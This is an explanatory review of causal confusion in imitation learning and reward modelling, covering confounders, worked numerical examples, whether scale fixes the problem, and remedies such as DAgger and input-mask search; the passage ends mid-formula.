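# Approaches to solving causal confusion in AI alignment

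## What causal confusion is and what a remedy must achieve

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a variable that predicts the right answer in its training data but does not cause it. The model does well while the variable and the answer go together, but fails when a new setting or, quite often, the model's own actions separate them. The term comes from research on machines that learn by imitating people, and some papers call the same fault "causal misidentification". Causal confusion matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, because many systems learn their goals from recordings of what people did or records of which of two outputs people preferred. A system that learns the wrong variable from such data can pass every check that uses more data of the same kind.

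### Imitation, reward models and causal graphs

The simplest setting is behavioural cloning. An expert performs a task while a system records what they observe and do. Supervised learning then fits a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. A car that clones a commuter learns to output the steering and pedal positions the commuter would have used. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an ordinary regression problem, solved by collecting demonstrations, choosing a model and a loss function, and minimising the loss. Unlike ordinary predictions, though, a policy's predictions become actions once it is deployed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that training covers the states the expert visited, whereas each action of the deployed policy changes the states it will meet next. The resulting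 gap between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is usually called covariate shift.

A reward model learns from judgements instead of actions. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to score the preferred output higher, and a second model then trains to earn high scores. Suppose the raters prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers in their sample are also longer. A reward model that scores length fits the comparisons well, and the second model learns to be long-winded. Length has become a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

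To say exactly what has gone wrong in such cases, researchers draw causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, borrow a farm from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and sprinkler and rain together affect how slippery the pavement is. The season is a confounder: it influences two other variables and so makes them correlate, although neither acts on the other. The graph also splits the joint probability into one factor per variable:

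P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

Suppose the farmer waters mostly in dry months. Days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes are then mostly days without rain, so P(slippery | sprinkler) reflects the weather as well as the watering. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes regardless of the season is an intervention, written do(sprinkler). It removes the arrow from season to sprinkler, and with it the factor P(sprinkler | season), but leaves the other factors unchanged. P(slippery | do(sprinkler)) therefore describes the effect of watering, averaged over the farm's actual weather.

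The two quantities can rank treatments in opposite orders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age also affects recovery, but the clinic's records omit it. When the model's one free parameter is 0.2, a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. An analyst relying only on the records would therefore choose treatment 1, even though 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0 and only 20% if everyone received treatment 1.

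In imitation, X stands for what the policy observes and A for what the expert does. Cloning estimates P(A | X), which in a driving example is how often the expert braked in recorded moments that looked like the current one. P(A | do(X)) is how often the expert would brake if someone set the scene to look this way. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates this causal question from the question of how the learned policy will behave when deployed where the data arise differently. Recorded frequencies do not give P(A | do(X)) when a recorded variable reflects context that only the expert could see.

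### The diagnosis, in Pong and on the road

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two policies that learn to drive from recordings of an expert. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings, but on the road the second drives well, while the first brakes only when the indicator is already on because it treats an effect of braking as a cause. The symptom to look for is therefore a policy that performs worse when given more information. The paper divides the inputs into causes, which affect the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which do not. Nuisance variables still correlate with the action because the previous state and action affect everything in the current state.

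They produced that symptom on purpose in five standard tasks, including the Atari game Pong. They trained policies on two versions of each task, one with the ordinary observation and one that also showed the expert's previous action, printed as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both versions, and every policy reached almost zero error on expert data held out from training. With ordinary observations, the rewards in play rose towards the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same rewards, or failed completely. The clearest case was Pong, where the policy that saw the number had lower validation loss (the error on held-out expert data) but earned less reward when it played. The strength of a variable's correlation with the expert's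 action doesn't reveal whether it is a nuisance variable either. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the nuisance variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707.

The experimenters planted the nuisance variable themselves in these tests. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), where nobody planted one. That paper trained policies to imitate the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames. The policies saw a front view and an overhead view of the traffic, and in some versions the overhead view also showed the car's own recent path. The table gives the results for an overhead view that turns with the car. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the held-out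 expert actions, so lower is better. Distance is how far the car drove on average before the game had to intervene.

| Overhead view | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The path history improved the prediction of the expert but nearly halved the distance driven. The same happened when Wang and colleagues kept north at the top of the overhead view, with perplexity improving from 0.969 to 0.853 and distance falling from 235.85 to 96.70. The collision counts vary a lot from run to run, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction is clear. The comparison doesn't establish why driving got worse. Wang and colleagues blamed behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and the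 table doesn't show which part of the history the policy was using.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right at every instant except when the light turns green, but on a real road it would never set off. They expect this "copycat" behaviour wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out past actions from its inputs. In six simulated robot tasks, they gave cloned policies the two latest observations, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative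 to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn, and some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

The most direct evidence comes from *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), which cloned an expert flight planner for a simulated drone from about 5.5 million frames. On held-out expert frames, the policy's first velocity command had a median error of 0.02 m/s, but the policy failed all 60 of its missions through simulated forests. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the command by 0.01 m/s, while swapping the record of the last command changed it by 0.85 m/s. The policy was almost ignoring the camera and the goal and repeating its last command. This adds almost no error on expert recordings, where each command lies within about 0.02 m/s of the one before. Lee trained only one policy per recipe, but the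 swap effect is large enough to leave little doubt that this one had learned to repeat itself.

### A brake light, with numbers

An invented car makes the mechanism easy to compute. None of the numbers below comes from an experiment.

At each time step, a hazard is either present or absent. A hazard that is present persists to the next step with probability 0.8. If there is none, one appears with probability 0.05. A hazard is therefore present 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. The expert sees the hazard perfectly and brakes exactly when it is present. The learner gets a camera reading of "hazard" or "clear", which is right 90% of the time and errs at random. It also sees the brake light, which shows whether the car braked at the *previous* step. The table sorts 1,000 typical recorded steps by these two inputs.

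| Light | Camera | Steps | Expert brakes | Expert does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | hazard | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| on | clear | 52 | 16 | 36 |
| off | hazard | 112 | 36 | 76 |
| off | clear | 688 | 4 | 684 |

Copying the light matches the expert on 920 of these steps (92%), because hazards seldom come or go between one step and the next. Following the camera matches on 90%. The best rule that uses both inputs takes the expert's more frequent choice in each row, so it brakes only if the light is on *and* the camera reports a hazard, and it matches on 94%. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of fitting a model to minimise its average error on the training data, would select this rule, and more recordings of the same kind would confirm it.

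When the car follows this rule, the light shows what the car itself did one step earlier, not what the expert did. If the car starts with the light off, it never brakes, because it can brake only once the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes. If it starts with the light on, it brakes until the first "clear" reading and never again. The car that never brakes hits every hazard, yet its average agreement with the expert is still 80%, because 80% of steps have no hazard.

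In the causal graph, the previous hazard is a confounder of the light and braking. It led the expert to brake, which switched on the light, and it tended to persist, which led the expert to brake again. The learner never observes it directly. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is 0.8 and P(brake | light off) is 0.05. If a coin flip set the light at each step, both probabilities would be 0.2, the overall frequency of hazards, because the expert does not look at the light. In symbols, P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.2. The camera rule would also move from last place to first.

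| Rule | Agreement on recorded steps | Agreement when a coin sets the light | Agreement when the car drives, light off at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the light | 92% | 50% | 80%, never brakes |
| Follow the camera | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Brake only if both say so | 94% | 85% | 80%, never brakes |

The hazard causes the expert to brake, not the light or the camera reading. The reading is a noisy measurement of the hazard, but it remains useful because its link to the hazard does not depend on who is driving, whereas the light's link depends on the driver's own past actions.

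### Two sources of confusion

The invented car goes wrong because the best-fitting rule itself uses a nuisance variable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and gives the example of a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored it would score worse on the recorded data. But in actual use, the network has to diagnose lesions before any doctor has marked them.

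Often, though, a good rule fits the data but other rules fit equally well, a condition D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. In every demonstration, finding the bowl works as well as finding the cup. The same problem arises for the car if it has a perfect camera and the data include only the steps at which the hazard neither appeared nor vanished. The light and the camera then agree at every step, both rules score 100%, and accidents of training determine which one the car learns. If the missing 8% of steps are restored, the camera rule still scores 100% but the light rule scores 92%.

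The distinction matters because the two faults need different remedies. To tell them apart, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model several times, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and test each copy in conditions unlike the training data. A defect shared by all copies suggests a structural failure. If the copies perform similarly on held-out data but diverge in the new conditions, the training data did not determine which solution the model would learn. D'Amour and colleagues found such divergence in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

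*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that "causal" is the wrong word for this failure. De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observes all the relevant variables, so P(A | X) equals P(A | do(X)). Cloning would then recover the expert if it had unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the policy fails because it has too little data or belongs to a class of models that cannot represent the expert. Feedback then compounds its mistakes, because one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input at the next step and leads to another. Spencer and colleagues accept that a confounder hidden from the learner would defeat cloning even with infinite data.

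In the car example, each side seems to be right about a different case. With a perfect camera, the learner sees everything that matters, and fuller recordings fix the confusion. With the 90% camera, part of the hazard stays hidden and the light makes up for some of what the camera misses, so the rule that fits best never brakes. Real learners seldom see everything the expert saw, so the second case is hard to rule out.

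### What a remedy must supply

Recordings alone cannot always reveal cause and effect. A second driver might ignore the road and watch the dashboard, braking with probability 0.8 when the light is on and 0.05 when it is off. This driver's sequence of lights and pedal presses would have the same statistics as the expert's. The camera record would expose this driver, but the problem is general. Kaddour and colleagues show that even in the sprinkler example, reversing some of the arrows gives a graph that fits the observations just as well. The coin distinguishes the two drivers because only the second driver's braking follows it.

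Every remedy therefore has to add something that the original recordings lack. A remedy can add new data, such as the coin or the expert's answers in situations that the learner got itself into. For example, De Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible subset of inputs, then use expert queries or trial runs to find the right one. A remedy can also add an assumption, for instance that the true causes relate to the action in the same way in every environment while nuisance correlations vary. Or it can add human knowledge of what matters: *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while they performed the task, and Wen and colleagues tell the learner that the previous action is the nuisance variable.

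Methods that drop one requirement usually add another. Earlier methods needed some combination of an expert available to query, knowledge of the expert's reward function and a causal graph drawn up in advance. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs none of these, but it requires control over the state in which each demonstration begins. In two small simulated control tasks, its method performed nearly as well as a policy whose confusing inputs a person had removed by hand. It is unclear whether anyone could control the starting state in real settings such as motorway driving.

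### How to tell whether a remedy worked

The test has to break the correlation and then measure performance, either by running the policy so that its actions have consequences or by changing the suspect input directly. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress test" for evaluations designed to probe what a model relies on. Held-out accuracy cannot be the test, because it ranks the only rule fit to drive the invented car last, at 90, behind the other two at 94 and 92.

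Researchers score many self-driving planners "open-loop", comparing the planned path with a human driver's recorded path while the planner controls nothing. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own status, such as its speed, dominates these scores, so a planner can do well while paying little attention to the road. About three quarters of nuScenes, the dataset used for these scores, is simple straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always correct. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) found that setting the velocity input to zero raised the path error of VAD, an established planner, by more than 800%.

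This test shows that the planner relies heavily on speed, but not how much of that reliance is misplaced. Speed is a legitimate input for driving, and a false reading of zero in a moving car would disrupt even a sound planner. Substituting a plausible value from another moment, as Lee did with the drone, gives a clearer result, but the most important test is to let the system drive. Testing must also cover variables that aren't yet under suspicion. When Lee withheld the last command from the drone's policy, the policy began to copy the drone's measured velocity instead.

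## Whether more passive data and larger models are enough

The simplest remedy for causal confusion would be to use more recordings, a larger network and longer training, and change nothing else. Recordings are passive data, meaning the learner watches and never acts. Large language models get most of their knowledge this way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people have already written.

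### The argument that scale will not help

In 2022, alignment researchers debated an argument that models trained this way could stay causally confused however large they grew. It has four steps.

1. Developers fit large models to a fixed body of data by empirical risk minimisation.
2. The data leave out some of the causes at work, and these hidden causes vary from one setting to another. Correlations that depend on them vary too.
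3. People then use the models to act, for example to control a machine, and not only to predict.
4. A model that acts creates situations that the data do not contain, so errors that never showed in its predictions appear in its actions.

Proponents of the argument distinguished three hopes about scale: that it will make models competent, that it will lead them to understand human concepts, and that it will lead them to reason with those concepts. They thought causal confusion was most likely to prevent the third and least likely to prevent the first. If so, it would mainly harm alignment, because a capable model that is confused about its goal can skilfully pursue the wrong one.

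The argument depends mostly on the step about hidden causes. The example in the debate was a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, and a model that has data on the clothes and purchases but not the weather. When the person wears shorts, the chance that they buy ice cream is 90% if it is sunny and 25% if it is not. The remaining details are invented. People wear shorts on 70% of sunny days and 10% of other days, shorts have no effect on appetite, and there are two towns, one sunny on 80% of days and the other on 20%.

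The original argument computed the chance of ice cream given shorts as

0.90 × P(sun) + 0.25 × P(no sun)

The argument's formula gives 77% in the sunny town and 38% in the grey one. Because the sun is the only confounder here, these figures are P(ice cream | do(shorts)), or how often people would buy ice cream if someone made them wear shorts every day. A model fitted to the records would instead learn the chance of ice cream on a day with shorts. People wear shorts mostly when it is sunny, so the correct weight on sun for that chance is P(sun | shorts), which is 97% in the sunny town and 64% in the grey one. With these weights, the chance of ice cream is 88% and 66%.

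| | Sunny town | Grey town | Equal numbers of days from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream on recorded days with shorts | 88% | 66% | 82% |
| Ice cream on recorded days without shorts | 62% | 30% | 41% |
| Ice cream if everyone had to wear shorts | 77% | 38% | 58% |
| Ice cream if nobody could wear shorts | 77% | 38% | 58% |

The argument still holds after the correction, though the gap between the towns shrinks from 39 points to about 21. A model trained on both towns learns 82%, which is too low for one and too high for the other. More days from the same mixture only make that estimate more precise. Adding data from the town where the model will be used does not solve the problem unless the weather across the whole training set matches the weather in that town.

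The difference between the two formulas matters more once somebody acts on the model. A shopkeeper who reads the pooled records could conclude that giving away shorts would double ice cream sales, from 41% of days to 82%. The last two rows show that free shorts would not change sales.

### Could a large enough model work it out?

Critics of the argument pointed out that text describes causes as well as correlations. People usually learn that the moon causes tides or that tiny organisms cause mould by reading it rather than by experiment, and a language model can do the same. It can also read a great deal of advice on telling correlation from causation. Defenders accepted that models would learn to discuss causality, but doubted that this knowledge would be robust or that models would use it in their own reasoning. For example, a model might explain why giving away shorts doesn't increase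 ice cream sales, but still forecast higher sales after a giveaway.

Another objection was that a deep network can infer a variable that nobody recorded. If the records name the town, a network can learn to forecast 88% for one town and 66% for the other. That corrects the forecasts but not the shopkeeper's mistake, since shorts still correlate with sunshine within each town. To correct the mistake, the network needs each day's weather, which it might infer from, say, sunscreen purchases. The defenders answered that fixed data cannot confirm which hidden variable, or which of its values, is the right one. Both sides cited the geneticist Gregor Mendel in their support. He inferred that hereditary factors existed without seeing one, but he did so by choosing which plants to cross, which is an intervention.

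The invented car with the brake light, where the hidden variable is the hazard, shows a different difficulty. A larger model with a memory could combine successive camera readings. Braking only after two "hazard" readings in a row would agree with the expert on 92.2% of steps, whether the expert or the network was driving. But nothing in cloning favors this rule when the light is available, because the light in the recordings shows exactly whether there was a hazard one step earlier, and past camera readings add no information to that. The network infers the hazard from the light, the one input that will stop being reliable once the car drives itself.

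A third objection, based on compression, is plausible when the causal rule is also the one that best fits the data. A model that predicts well has in effect found a short description of its data, and few short descriptions can cover a vast dataset. On this view, confusions are shallow patterns that compress poorly, so a growing model discards them and keeps the true causal structure. But in the example of the 90% camera, the best-fitting rule uses the light, so a model that compresses well will keep using the light.

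A large model may also learn both the causal structure and the nuisance correlations, because both reduce its error. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected data, might then only need to change which of them the model uses. Defenders replied that fine-tuning on more recordings with the same kind of objective could teach the model the nuisance correlations of the new setting. They expected training on the consequences of the model's own actions to work better, but left open whether it would be enough.

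### Learning to experiment by watching

Experiments from 2023 gave the critics better evidence than the observation that text discusses causes. Researchers trained agents to imitate an expert that began each task by intervening on variables to find out which affected which, then used what it learned to reach a goal. The agents never intervened during training. When allowed to act in new tasks, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. The result also held in a more complex environment that the agents saw as images. Explanations in ordinary language allowed agents to generalise correctly even when the training data completely confounded the relevant features. Language models trained only to predict text could learn an intervention strategy from a few worked examples with explanations in the prompt.

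Cloning succeeds here because the expert has no private information. Its next action depends on the results of its experiments, which are in the recording. The equivalent for the car would be recordings of a mechanic who switches the brake light on and off in each unfamiliar vehicle and watches whether anything else changes. A learner could copy that procedure and discover that a new car's light has no effect on the road, even without a recording of that car. This only works if the recordings show people experimenting, which ordinary commuters don't do. The learner also has to be free to experiment after training, when a wrong guess may cause harm.

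In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of shifts in its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have gotten, and each shift changes how some variables in the environment are generated. As regret falls to zero, the reconstructed model becomes exact.

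An example illustrates the proof. Suppose a driver has no camera, and hitting a hazard is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. The driver should brake whenever the chance of a hazard is above 10%. An outsider who does not know the hazard rate clears the road on a random share of steps, tells the driver the share, and slowly raises it. If a perfect driver switches from braking to not braking when the share reaches one half, the remaining hazard rate is 10%, which is half the original, so the original rate was 20%. Repeating this with different interventions recovers the rest of the model.

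The theorem shows that no agent can be robust to every such shift without knowing what causes what. But low error on one set of recordings is a much weaker result than low regret under many shifts, and the theorem does not show that scaling leads from the first to the second. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its reward, whereas the car's trouble begins when its own braking changes its later inputs. And an agent with an accurate causal model can still use it to pursue a proxy goal.

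### Scaling up the imitation of video game players

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) measured how model size and the amount of training data affect causal confusion. Experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of 3D video games, including *Doom*, *Need for Speed* and *Minecraft*. The recordings contain roughly 600 million screen images, each paired with the player's keyboard and mouse actions. The model, Pixels2Play, learned to predict those actions. For the scaling tests, the team trained versions with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on between 6% and 100% of a fixed set of about 500 million images.

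Pixels2Play also takes its previous actions as input, the kind of input that misled the Pong policies and the drone. The team kept it because without it the model acted almost continuously, while people hold a direction for seconds at a time or pause to look around. When trained on little data and with a simpler output stage, the model showed pronounced causal confusion.

Before the large runs, the team built a toy problem that works like the invented car, except that the network sees every obstacle perfectly and also receives three inputs of random noise. The measure of causal correctness was

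c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

The score is zero for a network that responds equally to the light and the obstacle, and infinite for a perfect one. Every network with at least one non-linear layer came close to the correct rule, and deeper networks did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, which is surprising because a linear rule solves the problem. With the usual loss function, a single linear layer amounts to logistic regression, which gradient descent should solve here given enough steps. The failure may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the lack of depth.

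In the toy problem, the causal rule is also the rule that fits best, but the measure c gives a very different answer for the invented car. A model that has learned the recorded frequencies exactly brakes with probability 0.32 when only the camera signals a hazard and 0.31 when only the light is on, so c is about 0.04 in natural logarithms. Unlimited recordings from the same camera and a network of any depth would not change this value. Better information about the hazard would fix the problem, since raising the camera's accuracy from 90% to 99% would lift c to about 3.1, and above 95% the best-fitting rule is to follow the camera.

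For the full games, Yue and colleagues could not specify in advance which features should matter, so they measured how much the model's output depended on the images. They replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from another scene in the same game and kept the past actions the same. Their "causality score" was the resulting change in the predicted distribution of actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The score rose with model size and the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames.

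The score is good evidence that larger models copy their previous actions less blindly, but weaker evidence that they use the right parts of the image. A driving policy that relied on a dashboard brake light, or a shooter-game policy that relied on an irrelevant icon, would score well because those cues are in the image. It is also unclear what score a player that used the right cues would get. Scores kept rising after models had begun to overfit, and partway through training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames could score higher than the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the test loss.

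Test loss fell smoothly with more data. For the largest model it followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports power laws of the same type for imitation learning more widely. The exponent here means that halving the part of the loss that data can remove takes about 19 times as many frames. The constant 1.111 is the part that no amount of data removes. It covers whatever the inputs leave undetermined, which includes players' arbitrary choices and anything they knew that the model could not see. The curve cannot separate the two, so it gives no warning of a hidden confounder.

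The models' play improved less than one might expect from the loss curves. The team built two simple games for automatic testing and ran each of the four main models 16 times in both.

| Model | Seconds per lap, Hovercraft (lower is better) | Hits scored minus hits taken, Simple-FPS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 |
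| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |
| 600 million, first trained on unlabelled video | 38 | 24 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, and most of the differences in average score are much smaller than them, though the largest model's scores varied the least. In commercial games, people counted faults such as walking into walls, missing targets and standing idle, without knowing which model they were watching. Larger models did better overall.

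The last row of the table comes from the most direct test of whether more passive data is enough. Yue and colleagues trained a separate model to guess which keys a player was pressing from the video alone, then used it to label about ten times as much footage as the players had recorded. Training on this footage first gave the 600-million-parameter model a substantially lower test loss, meaning it predicted players better. But it played the two test games about as well as it did without the extra footage, and human judges did not significantly prefer it. They suspect that the extra footage taught it movements that belonged to other games.

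A maze in *Quake* shows that an action can be vital to a task but have little effect on the loss. The player has to press three red buttons to open a door, but people often press them in passing, while turning, so leaving a press out barely changes the recorded path. The model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without instructions and about 80% with the written instruction "press the red button". The main comparison had only five runs per condition, but the instruction helped models of every size.

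The training data also included corrections from people who watched a trained model play and took over when it got stuck, so the training was not purely passive. These corrections made up less than 1% of the 8,300 labelled hours, but that could still be up to 83 hours, and they covered situations that ordinary recordings miss. The scaling results do not separate the effect of these corrections from the effect of size.

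On their project page, Yue and colleagues call scale a "practical, robust solution" for game-playing agents. Their paper concludes that scaling may be one approach to the problem, which fits the evidence better.

### Which confusion scale can remove

Scale helps most with causal confusion when several rules fit the training data almost equally well, as in the toy problem. More data then includes more moments when the nuisance variable and the true cause give different predictions, and a more flexible model can learn from them. If the recordings contain no such moments, a million steps are no better than a thousand, so the variety of the data matters more here than the amount.

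When the best-fitting rule uses the nuisance variable, more data of the same kind only reinforce that rule. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise find no guarantee that cloning will match an expert who acts on information the learner lacks. Scale could still help indirectly, by adding new sensors or records from which the model can recover the missing information. For a real system, nobody may know which case applies, and test loss can fall in either.

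### Models that also train on their own actions

The 2022 argument assumed models trained on a fixed dataset. That is still true of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. But frontier models now also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned reward. The model's own actions therefore become part of its training data. A hypothetical car trained this way would learn that it hits every hazard if it waits for the light before braking.

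That discovery depends on sometimes doing the right thing. A car that never brakes is never rewarded for braking, so it can't learn to brake until some randomness in its behaviour makes it try. Early evidence from language models is consistent with this. Lu (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check improved some causal reasoning skills, but only in models that were already competent enough. Answering questions about causes is also an easier test than acting well when some causes are hidden.

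Reinforcement learning can stop a model from relying on a correlation only if the correlation sometimes fails during practice. A robot that practises only in kitchens where the bowl is next to the cup can earn full reward by using the bowl to find the cup. The reward may also come from a reward model that developers trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, in which case the original argument about static training applies to the reward model.

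## Intervening to find what an expert's actions depend on

A learner can keep relying on a misleading correlation for as long as the correlation holds, so the direct remedy is to break it deliberately. Developers can do this in three ways in imitation learning. They can let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, run many candidate policies and compare their rewards, or choose the state in which each demonstration starts.

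De Haan and colleagues show why better statistical analysis of the existing recordings, though less work than intervening, tends to fail here. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from passive data, keeps an arrow from an input to the action only if the input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of such information, and the nuisance variable carried 0.027. All three values are close to zero, so the algorithm would remove all three arrows, implying that the expert's actions depend on none of these inputs. This happens because the game's physics determine the current state exactly from the previous state and action, so the current state adds no information. The same is true of anything that stays constant during an episode, such as the destination of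 a trip.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the best-known method of this kind.

1. Record the expert and clone a policy from the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
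4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole round in useless states.

The argument for DAgger concerns how errors accumulate. Suppose each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the states the *expert* visits. Over T steps, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because its mistakes compound. If ε is instead the disagreement on the states the *policy* visits, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 100 steps, an ε of 1% and u equal to 1, the limit falls from 100 to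 1. This advantage can disappear when mistakes are irreversible, since u can then be as large as T.

In the invented brake-light example, the cloned car brakes only if the light is on and the camera reports a hazard, so if it starts with the light off, it never brakes. The light therefore stays off throughout its first 1,000 steps of driving, while hazards are present on 200 of them, as before. The expert labels every step, and the learner adds these labeled steps to the 1,000 original ones.

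| Light | Camera | Expert brakes, expert driving | Expert would brake, learner driving | Chance of braking in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | hazard | 144 of 148 | no such steps | 97% |
| on | clear | 16 of 52 | no such steps | 31% |
| off | hazard | 36 of 112 | 180 of 260 | 58% |
| off | clear | 4 of 688 | 20 of 740 | 2% |

When only the camera signals a hazard, the chance that the expert brakes rises from 0.32 to 0.58. The best rule is now the camera rule, which is to brake only in the two rows where the camera reports a hazard. About 400 labelled steps of the learner's driving would have been enough to make it the best rule.

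Further rounds can make the learner worse. Once the camera rule is driving, the light shows what the camera reported one step earlier, which is useful evidence about the hazard. In these rounds the expert would brake on only 40% of the steps where the camera signals and the light is off. The pooled chance that the expert brakes on such steps falls to 54%, then 51%, and after the third round to just under 50%. The learner then goes back to requiring both signals and stops braking altogether, until the next round of failures corrects it. This is consistent with the guarantee of Ross and colleagues, which covers the best policy in the sequence and not the last one. Step 5 is therefore essential, and the validation has to let each policy drive.

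The DAgger experiments used two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller learned to imitate a person's steering from the screen image. Training on more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were all alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after fifteen. At roughly 1,000 labels a lap and five labels a second, fifteen laps take about 50 minutes of human steering.

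In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Cloning again stopped improving with more expert data, and Mario often ended up pressed against an obstacle. DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Ross and colleagues explain that the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of getting unstuck. But the clone's inputs also included Mario's last six actions, and a policy that just repeated "right" would have got stuck in the same way. DAgger fixes both faults, so its success doesn't show which one was present.

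### Searching over which inputs to use

DAgger retrains the whole policy. If the policy's only fault is using an input it should ignore, finding that input should take far fewer questions than retraining does. De Haan and colleagues set out to do this.

They represent each hypothesis about the expert as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and hides the rest. There are 2ⁿ masks. Instead of training that many networks, they train one that receives both the masked inputs and the mask:

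π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item, so a zero in the mask sets the matching input to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one that happens to equal zero. Each training step draws a mask at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the inputs left visible.

The search for the right mask can then use rewards. The system draws a mask, runs its policy for an episode, and notes the total reward R. After each episode it fits a linear formula to all the results so far:

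R ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

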